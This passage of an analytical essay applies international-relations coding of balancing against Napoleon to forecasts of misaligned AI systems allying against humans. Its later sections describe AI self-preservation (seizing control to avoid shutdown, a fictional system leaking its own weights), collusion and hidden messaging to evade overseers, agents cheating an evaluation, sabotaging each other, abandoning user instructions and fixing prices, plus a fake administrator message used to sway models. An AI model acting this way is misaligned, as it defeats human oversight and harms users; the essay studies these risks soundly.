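Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, also argue that states did not balance against Napoleonic France until 1813–1815. They consider the Soviet Union no greater a threat to the international system than France was, yet states did balance against the Soviets. They reject the usual explanation that the Cold War was bipolar and Napoleonic Europe multipolar, because they think both systems were bipolar in threat but not in power.

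According to Whiteneck, they also hold that France's opponents had far greater resources and that military conditions favoured defence. They attribute the lack of balancing to Napoleon's use of threats and rewards. Each victory made his next threat more believable, so a government that doubted its allies could prefer to take a reward for staying out.

Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 14 decisions against France unless balancing requires a very broad or lasting coalition. If all four great powers have to fight on the same side, only one of the five moments, autumn 1813, qualifies. Requiring at least two continental powers to fight together for a year gives the same result, because the coalition of 1805 broke up within about four months and Prussia and Russia fought together for only nine months in 1806–07.

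A rule like this works for studying when Europe managed to contain France. It works less well for studying whether states tried to, because a coalition that lost quickly was still an attempt. The comparison with the Cold War has a similar weakness. NATO lasted for decades, but it never had to survive the loss of a capital or an army, as the coalitions against Napoleon did.

Continental great powers went to war with France in 1805, 1806 and 1809. These repeated challenges seem hard to reconcile with Gilpin's theory of long, unchallenged hegemonies, although the two Elmans, in Elman and colleagues, thought the theory could easily accommodate French dominance from 1799 to 1813.

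### Whiteneck's longer view

Whiteneck's 2001 article starts earlier and treats 1792–1815 as one struggle, in which Britain led five coalitions against France. He sees each peace with Napoleon as a temporary result of defeat, because states still wanted to oppose France and did so again when they could.

He also describes the same states as bandwagoning with Britain over the long term. For fifty years Britain had been building a network of trade agreements, whose members accounted for 54% of world trade by 1786. Joining Britain was therefore both balancing against France and bandwagoning for gain in Schweller's sense.

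Whiteneck supports his account with a list of ten occasions when states left British-led coalitions. Five followed losses in battle, two followed invasion or occupation, and one followed a threat of invasion. The other two had political causes, one a dispute over Poland and the other the policy of an anti-British tsar. The list mostly supports his account, but not his stronger statement that states signed treaties with France only after serious defeats.

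His rule implies leaving out states that stayed neutral or sided with France under a peace that followed defeat. In the original table, this removes Austria in 1806 and 1812, Prussia in 1809 and 1812, and Russia in 1809. The share of decisions against France then rises to 14 in 15, or 93%, with Prussia's neutrality in 1805 as the only exception.

But Walt's definition of bandwagoning includes giving in to a threat. Whiteneck has shown that much of the support for France was forced, which is a good argument against the claim that these states joined for profit, but forced support can still count as bandwagoning under Walt's definition.

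It also seems inconsistent to leave out submission under force but count all resistance under force, or the reverse. If a coder leaves out both the forced submissions and the resistance that the broad version of Schroeder's rule excludes, seven of the remaining eight decisions are against France. Five of those seven are Britain's, so the result is very weak evidence about Europe as a whole.

Whiteneck explains the timing of resistance with a simple game. A continental power, such as Austria, decides whether to join a coalition while France decides whether to threaten it or offer a reward. He ranks the outcomes for each from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). France always does better by threatening, so these are the outcomes that matter to Austria:

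| When France threatens Austria | Austria stays out | Austria joins the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Without active British leadership | 2 | 1 |
| With active British leadership | 1 | 4 |

Austria should therefore stay out when Britain is inactive and join when Britain provides money, ships and troops. Whiteneck calls joining a dominant strategy in the second case, meaning it is best whatever France does. This is a mistake, because if France offered a reward, Austria would get 3 by staying out and 2 by joining under his own numbers. The mistake does not affect the prediction, since France prefers to threaten.

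The prediction fits two of the five wars poorly. Prussia fought France in 1806 while formally at war with Britain. In 1812 Austria and Prussia sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia, even though Britain had an army in Spain and had increased its subsidies from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–1812. Whiteneck could answer that a British army in Spain did not protect Vienna or Berlin, but he would then need to specify how much British help, and how close, counts as active leadership.

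### Napoleon as the classic case of balancing

The older view has the simplest rule, which counts a moment as balancing if any great powers resisted France. Whenever France threatened to dominate Europe, some great powers fought it, and they eventually won. At least two of the four great powers were against France at each of the five moments, so this rule codes all five as balancing. Levy and Thompson, who also count coalitions, similarly find that balancing was frequent in Europe.

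This rule suits a theory about whether any state can dominate Europe. It is much less useful for predicting what a particular government will do, because a moment counts as balancing even if half the great powers are helping the conqueror, as they were in 1812. The result of five out of five is also partly due to the choice of dates, which all fall during wars.

### Rules, facts and motives

Most of the disagreement comes from the coding rules. Schroeder and a defender of the older view could agree on all twenty entries in the table and still disagree about whether Europe balanced. More historical research would not help until they agreed on whether to count attempts or successes, and whether to count all states or only great powers.

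Some disagreements are about facts, and documents can resolve them. Whiteneck says that Austria's defeat in 1805 allowed Napoleon to bring Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg under his influence. But Bavaria signed an alliance with France in August, before the fighting began, and Baden and Württemberg had followed by early October, before the Austrian army surrendered at Ulm. This timing is a problem for Whiteneck, who accepts that the case for bandwagoning would be persuasive if states had joined France before a war or battle.

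Historians also disagree about who organised the coalition of 1805. Whiteneck gives Britain the leading role. Schneid (2007), in *Taking John Bull by the Horns*, gives it to Russia, which pursued Austria until its government agreed. Russia and Austria reached an agreement in 1804, before either had a formal one with Britain, and hid their talks from the British ambassadors. Austria wanted British subsidies but preferred to negotiate for them through Russia. If Schneid is right, all the codes for 1805 stay the same, but Whiteneck's explanation for them becomes weaker.

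Motives are harder to establish. Whiteneck describes Tilsit as a humiliating peace that the tsar accepted to save his army and country. But Russia also gained the district of Białystok from Prussia, its defeated ally, and a free hand to take Finland from Sweden. Bavaria had reason to fear Austria, which invaded it in 1805, but it also gained the Tyrol when Austria lost. Whiteneck says France gave Spain a choice to "join or die", but Spain's chief minister, Manuel de Godoy, also saw the alliance of 1796 as a chance to regain power overseas at Britain's expense.

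The table lists all three states as siding with France, whatever their motives. Motives matter when the coder must decide whether a state gave in to a threat, as Walt would expect of some weak states, or joined for profit, as Schweller would expect. In these cases the same treaty often served both purposes, so a coder who has to choose one will be guessing.

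## Coding an alliance of AI systems against humans: when it would count as balancing

No group of AI systems has allied against humans, so coders have no records to study and can only ask how they would classify such an alliance. The forecast is that several misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with one another as well as with human goals, would join forces because humans stand in the way of all of them. If that would count as balancing, then how often states balance is some evidence of how likely it is. Otherwise, a high count of balancing may be irrelevant to the forecast or even evidence against it.

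### Why rivals might combine against humans

In the LessWrong forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues directly for the forecast. Ruthenis is responding to a proposal to build several AI systems that humans cannot fully trust, have them supervise one another, and rely on their rivalry to stop them from conspiring, so that humans stay safe.

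Ruthenis describes three ways in which superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any human, could cooperate anyway. First, very good reasoners may come to think alike, so each could predict the others' decisions, as you could predict an exact copy of yourself, and they could settle on a deal without exchanging a message. Second, they could plan to build a successor whose goals were a weighted mixture of their own, and hand it everything once humans were gone. Third, they could hide messages in ordinary text and computer code.

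But Ruthenis thinks the forecast needs none of this. Powerful parties that hate each other often exploit weaker ones together, and Ruthenis argues that they do so because they can negotiate with each other much more easily than with the weak. In the main example, two rival industrial nations want to colonise a tribe's land. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, but the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. Hints about the scheme come out at those meetings, the rival nation makes a better offer, and the two nations make a deal at the tribe's expense.

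This explains how rivals could reach a bargain that leaves out the weak, but not why they would agree on its terms. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes how two parties who both prefer a deal to no deal can still fail to make one because each holds out for different terms. If two AI systems would both gain from defeating humans but each insists on 70% of the proceeds, faster communication doesn't settle which of them gives way.

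A commenter on Ruthenis's post disputed the history, arguing that colonial powers mostly raced and fought one another, and that various tribes sided with one or another of them. The commenter also doubted that every AI system would be completely misaligned. Systems that partly shared human goals would probably form a coalition with humans, since those goals are what they would have in common, and the completely misaligned systems might form another in response. The commenter compared the two coalitions to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

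That comparison supports the commenter less than it seems to. The Soviet Union fought alongside the democracies from 1941 without sharing their values, so a common threat explains the coalition better than common goals do.

Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off, especially by playing both sides. The commenter replied that outcomes varied greatly, and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, probably in part because of whom they allied with. Both could be right, since colonial powers could fight each other for generations while the people whose land they wanted still lost most of it. But the forecast requires the strong to ally with each other, and the commenter's objection to that is serious.

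### Four situations

Neither Ruthenis nor the commenter codes the alliance as balancing or bandwagoning. The codes below are inferences from definitions that scholars wrote for states, and the strengths are invented. Each row gives the code for an alliance of all the AI systems against humans.

| Situation | Strengths | Against power | Against threat | For profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can still shut down or retrain every system | Humans 10; three systems, 3 each | Balancing | Balancing, if the systems expect humans to use this power against them | Balancing, if the systems want to keep what they have |
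| Each system is stronger than humanity | Humans 2; three systems, 5 each | Neither; closer to joint predation | Neither, unless humans can still endanger the systems | Joint predation; bandwagoning by any system that joins late for a share |
| One system is far ahead of humans and the other systems | Leader 12; two other systems, 3 each; humans 4 | Bandwagoning by the weaker systems | Bandwagoning if the weaker systems mainly fear the leader; balancing if they mainly fear humans | Bandwagoning, if the weaker systems join for a share |
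| Humans are divided, and each group has its own systems | One group 5, its system 4; the other group 4, its system 3 | Balancing only if all humans count as one actor | Depends on whom each system fears | Depends on what each system hopes to gain |

### When humans can shut the systems down

The forecast fits the power definition best when humans can still shut down or retrain every system. Humans are then the strongest actor, with ten points to the three systems' combined nine.

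The code can change as more systems join. A fourth system of the same strength would be joining the weaker side, with nine against the humans' ten. A fifth would be joining a coalition that already had twelve. The fifth system is bandwagoning by Schweller's reading of Waltz, but still balancing by Vasquez's reading, because humans remain the strongest single actor.

Waltz's theory applies under anarchy, and AI systems that humans can shut down at will are not under anarchy. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2025) models this case as a government punishing theft. The AI system can buy a resource or steal it. If punishing the theft costs humans less than tolerating it, the system expects punishment and buys. Humans in this model are much more like a government than a rival state, so an alliance against them would resemble a rebellion. Such an alliance meets the power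 definition of balancing, but counts of how states behave towards one another are a poor guide to how often it would happen.

Waltz also expected balancing only from states that are free to choose. Another commenter on Ruthenis's post points out that engineers often build software to handle one request and then keep no memory of it. An AI system built this way might lack information about who had sent a request or whether anyone was watching, and it would have little opportunity to negotiate. So the systems may be least able to form an alliance in the situation where it would most clearly count as balancing. If they stayed obedient, a coder could not fairly count that as evidence against Waltz's theory.

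Ruthenis answers that systems that can predict one another don't need to negotiate. But that argument is about superintelligent systems, which humans may already be unable to shut down reliably.

### When each system is stronger than humanity

Once every system is stronger than humanity, an alliance against humans no longer checks a stronger actor. The main danger to each system is then the other systems. Waltz's argument suggests that they would balance against each other, and humans might be useful allies. If two systems with five points each were fighting, humanity's two points could decide the outcome.

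Ruthenis describes powerful, mutually hostile systems and a weaker group that holds resources they want. This is joint predation. The closest parallels among the cases Schweller collected are the French and Spanish agreement to seize Naples and the attack on Venice eight years later. Such deals do happen, but a forecast that AI systems would make one should rest on how often strong states divide up weak ones. A high count of balancing against strong states does not support it.

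Thompson thinks rivalry between such systems could protect humans to some extent. In his second model, each system dominates one area, and humans can move some of their production to a rival's area if the local system takes too much. For example, a system that steals everything now might get 10 today but only 2 in every later period, because humans have left. If it takes less, it gets 6 in every period. Restraint therefore gives it 4 less today and 4 more in each later period, so it will hold back if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one.

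An alliance of the systems would close off that escape. Thompson lists collusion as one way humans could lose it, along with a single system becoming far stronger than its rivals. He still expects a patient ruler to tax humans rather than ruin them, because ruined people produce less. But humans would be worse off than if the systems competed. The alliance in his model works like a cartel, which is another reason not to call it balancing.

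His argument depends on humans producing something that the systems want. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models what happens as that stops being true. In the model, human leverage over AI has two parts: the share of its output that the AI would lose without human help, and the share that humans could destroy if bargaining failed. If the AI doesn't care about humans, humans can stay as well off as they were before AI only if these shares together exceed the share of resources they need.

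Suppose humans need 25% of resources. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without humans, and humans could destroy another 10%, their leverage is 40% and an acceptable deal is possible. If those figures fall to 3% and 2%, their leverage is only 5% and no acceptable deal is possible. Competition between AI systems for human partners doesn't solve the problem, because no system would give humans more than they add.

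Mohseni treats AI as a single party in most of the paper and so doesn't predict alliances between systems. But the measure could help a coder decide when humans have stopped being the actor to balance against, much as CINC helps identify the leading state. It also weakens the idea of humans as useful allies, because adding a hundredth of a point probably won't decide a contest between equals, though adding two points may.

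### When one system is far ahead

If one system is far ahead, balancing under the power definition would put humans and the weaker systems on the same side, contrary to the forecast. In this example, the leader has twelve points, and humans and the two weaker systems have ten between them. A weaker system that helped the leader against humans would be bandwagoning, and it might be the leader's next target.

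In a draft paper on whether to expect one superintelligence or several, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain why the leader would threaten other systems. Any rival that might become superintelligent could later block the leader's plans, so the leader has reason to attack such rivals as soon as it can. In their model, the leader wins if it can prepare its attack before the rival catches up and builds a defence. Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes 10. A rival that is 15 days behind survives because its defence is ready on day 25, but one that is 25 days behind loses because its defence wouldn't be ready until day 35.

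Under the same model, humans who controlled data centres or networks might help a coalition by slowing the attack to 40 days, which would save the second rival as well. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do argue that humans might keep some influence within a coalition, as small states sometimes do, even if most of the systems were misaligned.

Still, a shared danger doesn't guarantee that the coalition will form. The basic version of their model assumes that the systems attack and defend automatically and cannot bargain. A leader that could bargain might offer a weaker system a share of the gains, as Napoleon did with Bavaria. And if humans were about to retrain the weaker system, it might reasonably fear them more than it feared the leader. By Walt's definition, joining the leader would then count as balancing, as Belgium's alliance with the United States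 did.

### When humans are divided

The forecast treats humans as one side, but they may not act as one, as in AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Agent-4, a misaligned American system that expects its developers to shut it down, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. It then joins forces with Deep-1, a misaligned Chinese system. Without this alliance, each would probably end up powerless relative to the United States, so by the power definition they are balancing against the United States.

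However, each coalition contains both humans and AI systems, so this is not simply an alliance of AI against humans. Deep-1 works inside a Chinese company, and more than a dozen governments later start using Agent-4 because they fear American dominance. On the other side are the United States, its allies and Elara-3, a system that does share their goals.

A coder who stops in October records balancing, but waiting until December changes the code to a partition, because that month the three systems negotiate a division of the universe beyond Earth. Deep-1, by then called Deep-2, gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House, but the other two systems do not tell the governments that rely on them. For those governments, the outcome is very close to Ruthenis's story about the tribe.

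The scenario shows that a coder would have to choose a unit of analysis. The partnership between Agent-4 and Deep-1 consists of hundreds of thousands of running copies of the two systems, so a coder could count it as one alliance, two decisions to balance, or several hundred thousand decisions. The scenario can't show how likely any of these events are, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape it, found them a bit too fast and too optimistic.

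### What the systems expect humans to do

Under the threat definition, whether an alliance against humans counts as balancing depends on what the AI systems expect humans to do, as well as on how strong humans are. A system that expects humans to leave it running has much less reason to ally against them than one that expects them to erase its goals, even if humans are equally able to do either. A system "expects" something here if it acts as if it had predicted it, whether or not it is conscious.

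Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on this for a single system. The system earns a reward *r* in each period, and humans may shut it down for good with probability *p* in each period. It can instead pay a one-off cost *C* to seize control, after which nobody can shut it down. It values each period at γ times the one before. Its gain from seizing control is:

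γ*r* ÷ (1 − γ) − *C* − *r* ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

The last term is the value of staying under human control. With a reward of 1 and γ at 0.99, seizing control is worth 99 before subtracting the losses from doing so. The rest of the calculation depends on the risk of shutdown.

| Chance of shutdown in each period | Value of staying under human control | Highest cost worth paying to seize control |
|---|---|---|
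| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 0.1% | 90.99 | 8.01 |
| None | 100 | Nothing |

If the system loses 20 units of value by seizing control, it should do so when the chance of shutdown is 1% but not when it is 0.1%, even though humans are just as strong in both cases.

Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, so a system has no reason to look for allies. Suppose instead that the attempt can fail, that failure ends in shutdown, and that the cost is still 20. A system that faces a 1% risk of shutdown would then need about a 71% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. If it could reach 71% only with partners, it would have a motive for the alliance in the forecast. At a 0.1% risk, the attempt would not be worthwhile even if success were certain.

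This suggests that humans could make an alliance less likely by credibly promising to leave systems running, but humans' own expectations about the systems can undermine such a promise. In Saklakov's analysis, if a system would lose nothing by seizing control, humans who know this do best to shut it down first. The system then has good reason to fear shutdown, and each side's precautions confirm the other's suspicions.

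The other problem is that the model includes fear but not greed. The system earns the same reward before and after it seizes control, so it has nothing to gain except safety. Mohseni considers AI goals for which more resources are always useful. A system with such goals might attack humans who posed no danger to it, and a promise not to shut it down would do little to stop it. Schweller would not call this attack balancing, because the system would be trying to gain something it didn't have.

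As with states, a coder would need evidence from before the alliance to tell whether a system joined out of fear or greed. The coder would need this evidence for each system separately, because humans might plan to retire one and keep another. The system they planned to keep might see the other as the greater threat and side with humans.

### Bargaining instead of balancing

Theories of balancing are about who joins whom. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks instead why two sides with conflicting goals would fight when they could make a deal. He uses the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so there is usually a division that both would prefer to fighting.

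Suppose AI systems and humans each have a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of what they are fighting over, and the winner takes the rest. Fighting is then worth 40% of the original total to each side, so both would do better with any deal that gives each of them more than 40%. Goldstein gives two main reasons why they might still fight.

One is that they disagree about who would win. If the AI systems put their own chances at 70% and humans put theirs at 80%, the systems will want at least 56% and humans at least 64%, which is impossible because the shares total 120%. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought a war like this before, and many people may not take AI systems seriously as opponents.

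The other is that neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. The most important case is a shift in power. Suppose there are two rounds, each with an amount of 1 to divide. The winner of a war gets 0.8 in that round and in any later one, and the loser gets nothing. Humans have a 90% chance of winning in the first round but only a 5% chance in the second. Attacking in the first round is worth 0.72 per round to them, or 1.44 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 in the first round and 0.24 in the second, because by then the AI systems could expect 0.76 from a war. That total of 1.24 is less than 1.44, so humans do better by attacking in the first round. A binding promise from the AI systems about the second round could prevent the war, but they may have no way to make one.

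An off-switch causes a similar difficulty, because a system that accepts one becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. States spare each other's civilians and cities partly so that their own will be spared, and AI systems may have no civilians or cities to protect.

He leaves out systems that are dramatically stronger than humans, since they would lose almost nothing by fighting. His account therefore covers the period when humans can still fight back, which is also when an AI alliance against humans could count as balancing. But it doesn't require the systems to balance, because the same two problems could start a war whether the AI side is a single system, a swarm of copies or a union of different systems.

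The two approaches can therefore give different forecasts. If several AI systems allied against humans, but both sides agreed on their chances of winning a war and their relative power was stable, a theory of balancing would have predicted the alliance correctly, but Goldstein would expect a peaceful settlement. If a single system with no allies were growing in power very quickly, there would be no alliance to count, but Goldstein would see a serious risk of war.

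His reasoning also applies within an alliance of AI systems, although he doesn't develop the point. Systems that improve at different speeds have the same trouble trusting one another's promises that humans have trusting promises from AI systems. A slower system that helped defeat humans could then face a much stronger partner, with no way to hold it to the agreed division. Ruthenis's jointly built successor is meant to solve this problem, but the systems would have to rely on each other until it was finished.

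## Choosing the evidence for a forecast about AI systems

A forecaster can estimate how likely several AI systems are to ally against humans by starting from how often other actors allied in similar circumstances. Those past cases are the reference class. The choice of class matters a lot, because European great powers usually balanced against a state that came close to dominating the continent, while weaker states balanced less.

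### Four reference classes

| Reference class | What it would suggest about AI systems | Where it fits | Where it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European great powers facing a land hegemon | They would often ally against humans | A few strong actors with a common reason to fear for their survival | Great powers held their own territory and armies |
| Great powers facing a sea leader | They would seldom ally against humans, and some would side with them | A leader that wants trade more than conquest | Water kept the leader at a distance |
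| Systems outside Europe | They might try to ally, and would often fail | A strong actor that works to break up coalitions | Conquest often took generations |
| Weak states | Most would comply or hide | Little power to resist alone | Weak states rarely became strong within a few years |

The land cases fit best if humans are the strongest actor and AI systems act as if their survival depends on stopping humans. But an enemy had to conquer a great power to eliminate it, and great powers usually survived losing a war. Austria lost to Napoleon in 1805 and fought him again in 1809. An AI system that joined a failed attempt to stop humans would probably not get another chance, because humans could delete or retrain it. So it might have more to fear from humans than Austria had from France, but also more to lose by acting. We can't tell from the European record which would matter more.

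Scholars still disagree about why other states tolerated the leading sea power, and whether the sea cases fit depends on the reason. If those states tolerated it because it wanted markets rather than territory, the parallel is fairly good, since people mostly want work from AI systems. If they tolerated it because a fleet cannot reach an inland capital, the parallel fails, because humans own the computers that AI systems run on and so can reach them.

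Among the systems outside Europe, ancient China is the most useful case because Qin broke up hostile coalitions with bribes, threats and deception, and humans could similarly offer one AI system better treatment for reporting another. But AI systems are closer to European rulers in one respect, since those rulers knew the idea of a balance of power and language models learn from human writing, which contains that idea many times over.

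For AI systems that humans can switch off today, weak states seem the best of the four classes. A forecaster using that class would expect most systems to comply or keep quiet. This forecast is hard to check, because a system that was hiding would look the same as one content to obey. It may also go out of date quickly, since an AI system's successor could be far more capable within a year or two, whereas Belgium had no prospect of becoming the strongest state in Europe. A forecaster who uses the weak-state rate should say in advance what level of capability would justify switching to another class.

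### Features that states did not share

States cannot make fully binding promises, but they can discourage one another from breaking them by publishing treaties and remembering who broke earlier ones. AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. According to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, these agents deal with one another without a reputation to lose or a court to appeal to. States kept their alliance obligations about 75% of the time. That record is too optimistic a guide to AI systems if nothing takes the place of reputation and courts, and too pessimistic if the systems could prove to one another what they would do.

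AI systems might also coordinate without anything a coder would recognise as a treaty. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents left messages for one another in file names, creating a hidden message board. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

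The agents coordinated without permission to get the answers to their evaluation. This was not balancing, since there is no sign that they were trying to check a threat. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more inclined to defer to other agents. The incident also can't give us a rate because, as Anderson notes, an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. There is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others, but the agents most likely to do so may never have seen the board.

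Humans can also run copies of an AI system through thousands of invented crises to see whether it joins a coalition, and retrain it if it does. France could not do this to Austria. The nearest parallel in the Napoleonic cases is Spain, where many people went on fighting Napoleon after he replaced their king. Retraining may not work perfectly either, but testing and retraining give AI systems an extra reason to distrust each other, because a partner that was reliable last month may have been retrained since, or its offer of an alliance may be part of a test.

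### From a rate per system to a rate for a coalition

Suppose a forecaster concludes that each of four AI systems has a 60% chance of joining an alliance against humans. This figure is only an illustration, as is the 30% used below. It does not give a coalition of all four a 60% chance. If the systems decide independently, the chance that all four join is 0.6⁴, or 13%. The chance that at least two join is 82%:

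1 − 0.4⁴ − (4 × 0.6 × 0.4³) = 0.82

The terms after the 1 are the chance that no system joins and the chance that exactly one does. If each system has a 30% chance of joining, the chance that all four join falls to 0.8%, and the chance that at least two join falls to 35%.

The relevant figure depends on how many systems a coalition needs. If humans have ten points of strength and each of four systems has three, the coalition is stronger than humans only if all four join. If two systems could do serious damage by themselves, the relevant figure is the 82%.

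This calculation requires a rate per actor, which a study of individual states like Lauer's could supply. Levy and Thompson count coalitions instead. If coalitions formed on 60% of the occasions in a study like theirs, raising that figure to the fourth power would be a mistake, because the 60% already describes what several states did together.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because copies of one model often act alike. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave a branch of their code the same name. In another, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

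The next table shows what happens if copies of a model always make the same choice.

| The four systems | All four join, at 60% each | At least two join, at 60% each | All four join, at 30% each | At least two join, at 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent systems | 13% | 82% | 0.8% | 35% |
| Two copies each of two independent models | 36% | 84% | 9% | 51% |
| Four copies of one model | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |

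Copying makes a full coalition much more likely, but its effect on smaller coalitions is mixed. Two pairs of copies are more likely than four independent systems to produce a coalition of at least two, because only one of the two models has to decide to join. Four copies of a single model are less likely than four independent systems to produce one, because if one copy refuses, they all do.

The difference is larger when there are many systems. If a thousand systems each have an independent 1% chance of joining, at least two will almost certainly join, but we would expect only about ten. If all thousand are copies that act as one, there is a 99% chance that none joins and a 1% chance that all do. Anderson similarly warns of "sudden turns" by large groups of agents that share a model or an environment.

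### Language models in alliance games

Experiments on AI systems avoid the problem of comparing them to states, but few have examined alliances. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) contrasts the extensive work on language models in two-player games with the lack of research on how larger groups form coalitions.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested balancing by name. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, what a particular country should do in each of 100 scenarios about alliances. Each scenario offered balancing and one alternative: bandwagoning in 36 scenarios, an aggressive bid for more power in 33, and buck-passing in 31. For each of the five countries they examined most closely, every model recommended balancing most often.

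As Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, this is partly because balancing was an option in every scenario. A model that chose at random would recommend balancing 50% of the time and bandwagoning only 18% of the time, so it would appear to prefer balancing by almost three to one despite having no preference.

The models were also advising states rather than choosing their own allies. In the example Jensen and colleagues print, one answer begins with "Balance" and the other with "Bandwagon", so a model could easily recognise the question as a textbook debate. Scholars have mostly believed that states balance, and a model that imitates their writing would probably recommend balancing.

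Models have to choose their own allies in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They need coalitions, but their private agreements do not bind them, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had a range of language models play the game. In the main test, the model under study played France in 20 games against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. Players rated their relations on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

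Relations usually got worse as a player grew stronger, but it is unclear whether this was balancing, because Duffy and colleagues describe the result in two ways. In the main text, they write that the other players think less of the growing power. In the graph's caption, they write that the growing power increasingly sees everyone else as an enemy, which would not be balancing. Even if the others did turn against the leader, they may have been reacting to its attacks rather than its size. OpenAI's o3 typically built a large army and still kept good relations with the other players.

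Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. All four models kept most of their promises of neutrality, but broke 60–78% of their promises to attack together or to support another player's units. A coalition against humans would depend heavily on promises of joint attack and support. However, Diplomacy often rewards betrayal, so these rates may be much higher than in other settings.

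The prompt had a large effect on how aggressively the models played. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 59% of the time at first, but only 24% once it was told emphatically that holding never wins. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the basic prompt and nine of ten with the most aggressive one. Any rate of aggression measured in these games therefore depends partly on the prompt.

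In a separate test, all six other players began as Turkey's enemies, and Turkey had one phase of negotiation to win them over. A message posing as an administrator's command shifted their allegiances more than twice as far as the most successful ordinary form of persuasion. All six enemies ran on Mistral-Small, and the message might not work on stronger models. But the result suggests that an opponent could break up a coalition of AI systems using a method Qin did not have.

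Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a simpler game with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini. In each round, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. An agent does best by attacking while the others do nothing, and worst by doing nothing while another attacks. Chupilkin ran 80 games under each set of conditions:

| Conditions | Games that ended in war |
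|---|---|
| Two players | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who can exchange public messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who know there will be ten rounds | 100% |

Chupilkin links the higher figure for three players to the argument that a world with more great powers is more dangerous. But some of the increase occurs simply because a third agent is one more that can start a war. If each agent independently attacked in about 41% of games, that would produce the 65% war rate in two-player games and a 79% rate in three-player games, without any agent becoming more aggressive.

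However, the agents in a game all ran on the same model, and they probably did not act independently. About half of the two-player wars began with both agents attacking at once, but we would expect about a quarter if the agents were independent. If copies tend to attack together, a third copy adds less to the risk of war, so arithmetic probably explains less of the increase than the 79% suggests.

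This game cannot show balancing, because no agent could side with another against a third. It shows how models respond to a ranking of outcomes given in the prompt, and that they fight less when they can talk.

### Copies with conflicting instructions

One of Anthropic's experiments is closer to the situation being forecast because it involves three agents with incompatible goals. Researchers ran three copies of the same Claude model for four hours and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about one another at first, but they soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

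Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, one of its newer models, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or without a settlement.

Copies of one model therefore do not always act together, although the table of coalitions assumed they do. Different instructions can set them against each other. We can't tell from the experiment how often two agents combined against the third, because Anthropic sorted the endings only into force, passivity, truce and no settlement.

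In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene, which is the opposite of allying against humans. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers conceded. Those agents had agreed among themselves to abandon their users' instructions. This wasn't balancing, because no human was threatening them, but it shows that agents can make such a bargain and keep it without a court to enforce it.

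Agents also cooperated at the expense of others when this was profitable. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where each tried to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. They matched one another's prices to the penny even without a direct channel, by watching a public list. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also reports that agents tended to cooperate in a game where firms choose how much to produce, although the results depended on the prompt and the model.

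This is how a cartel behaves. An alliance of AI systems each stronger than humanity would work in much the same way, so these experiments may be a better guide to it than any count of alliances between states.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

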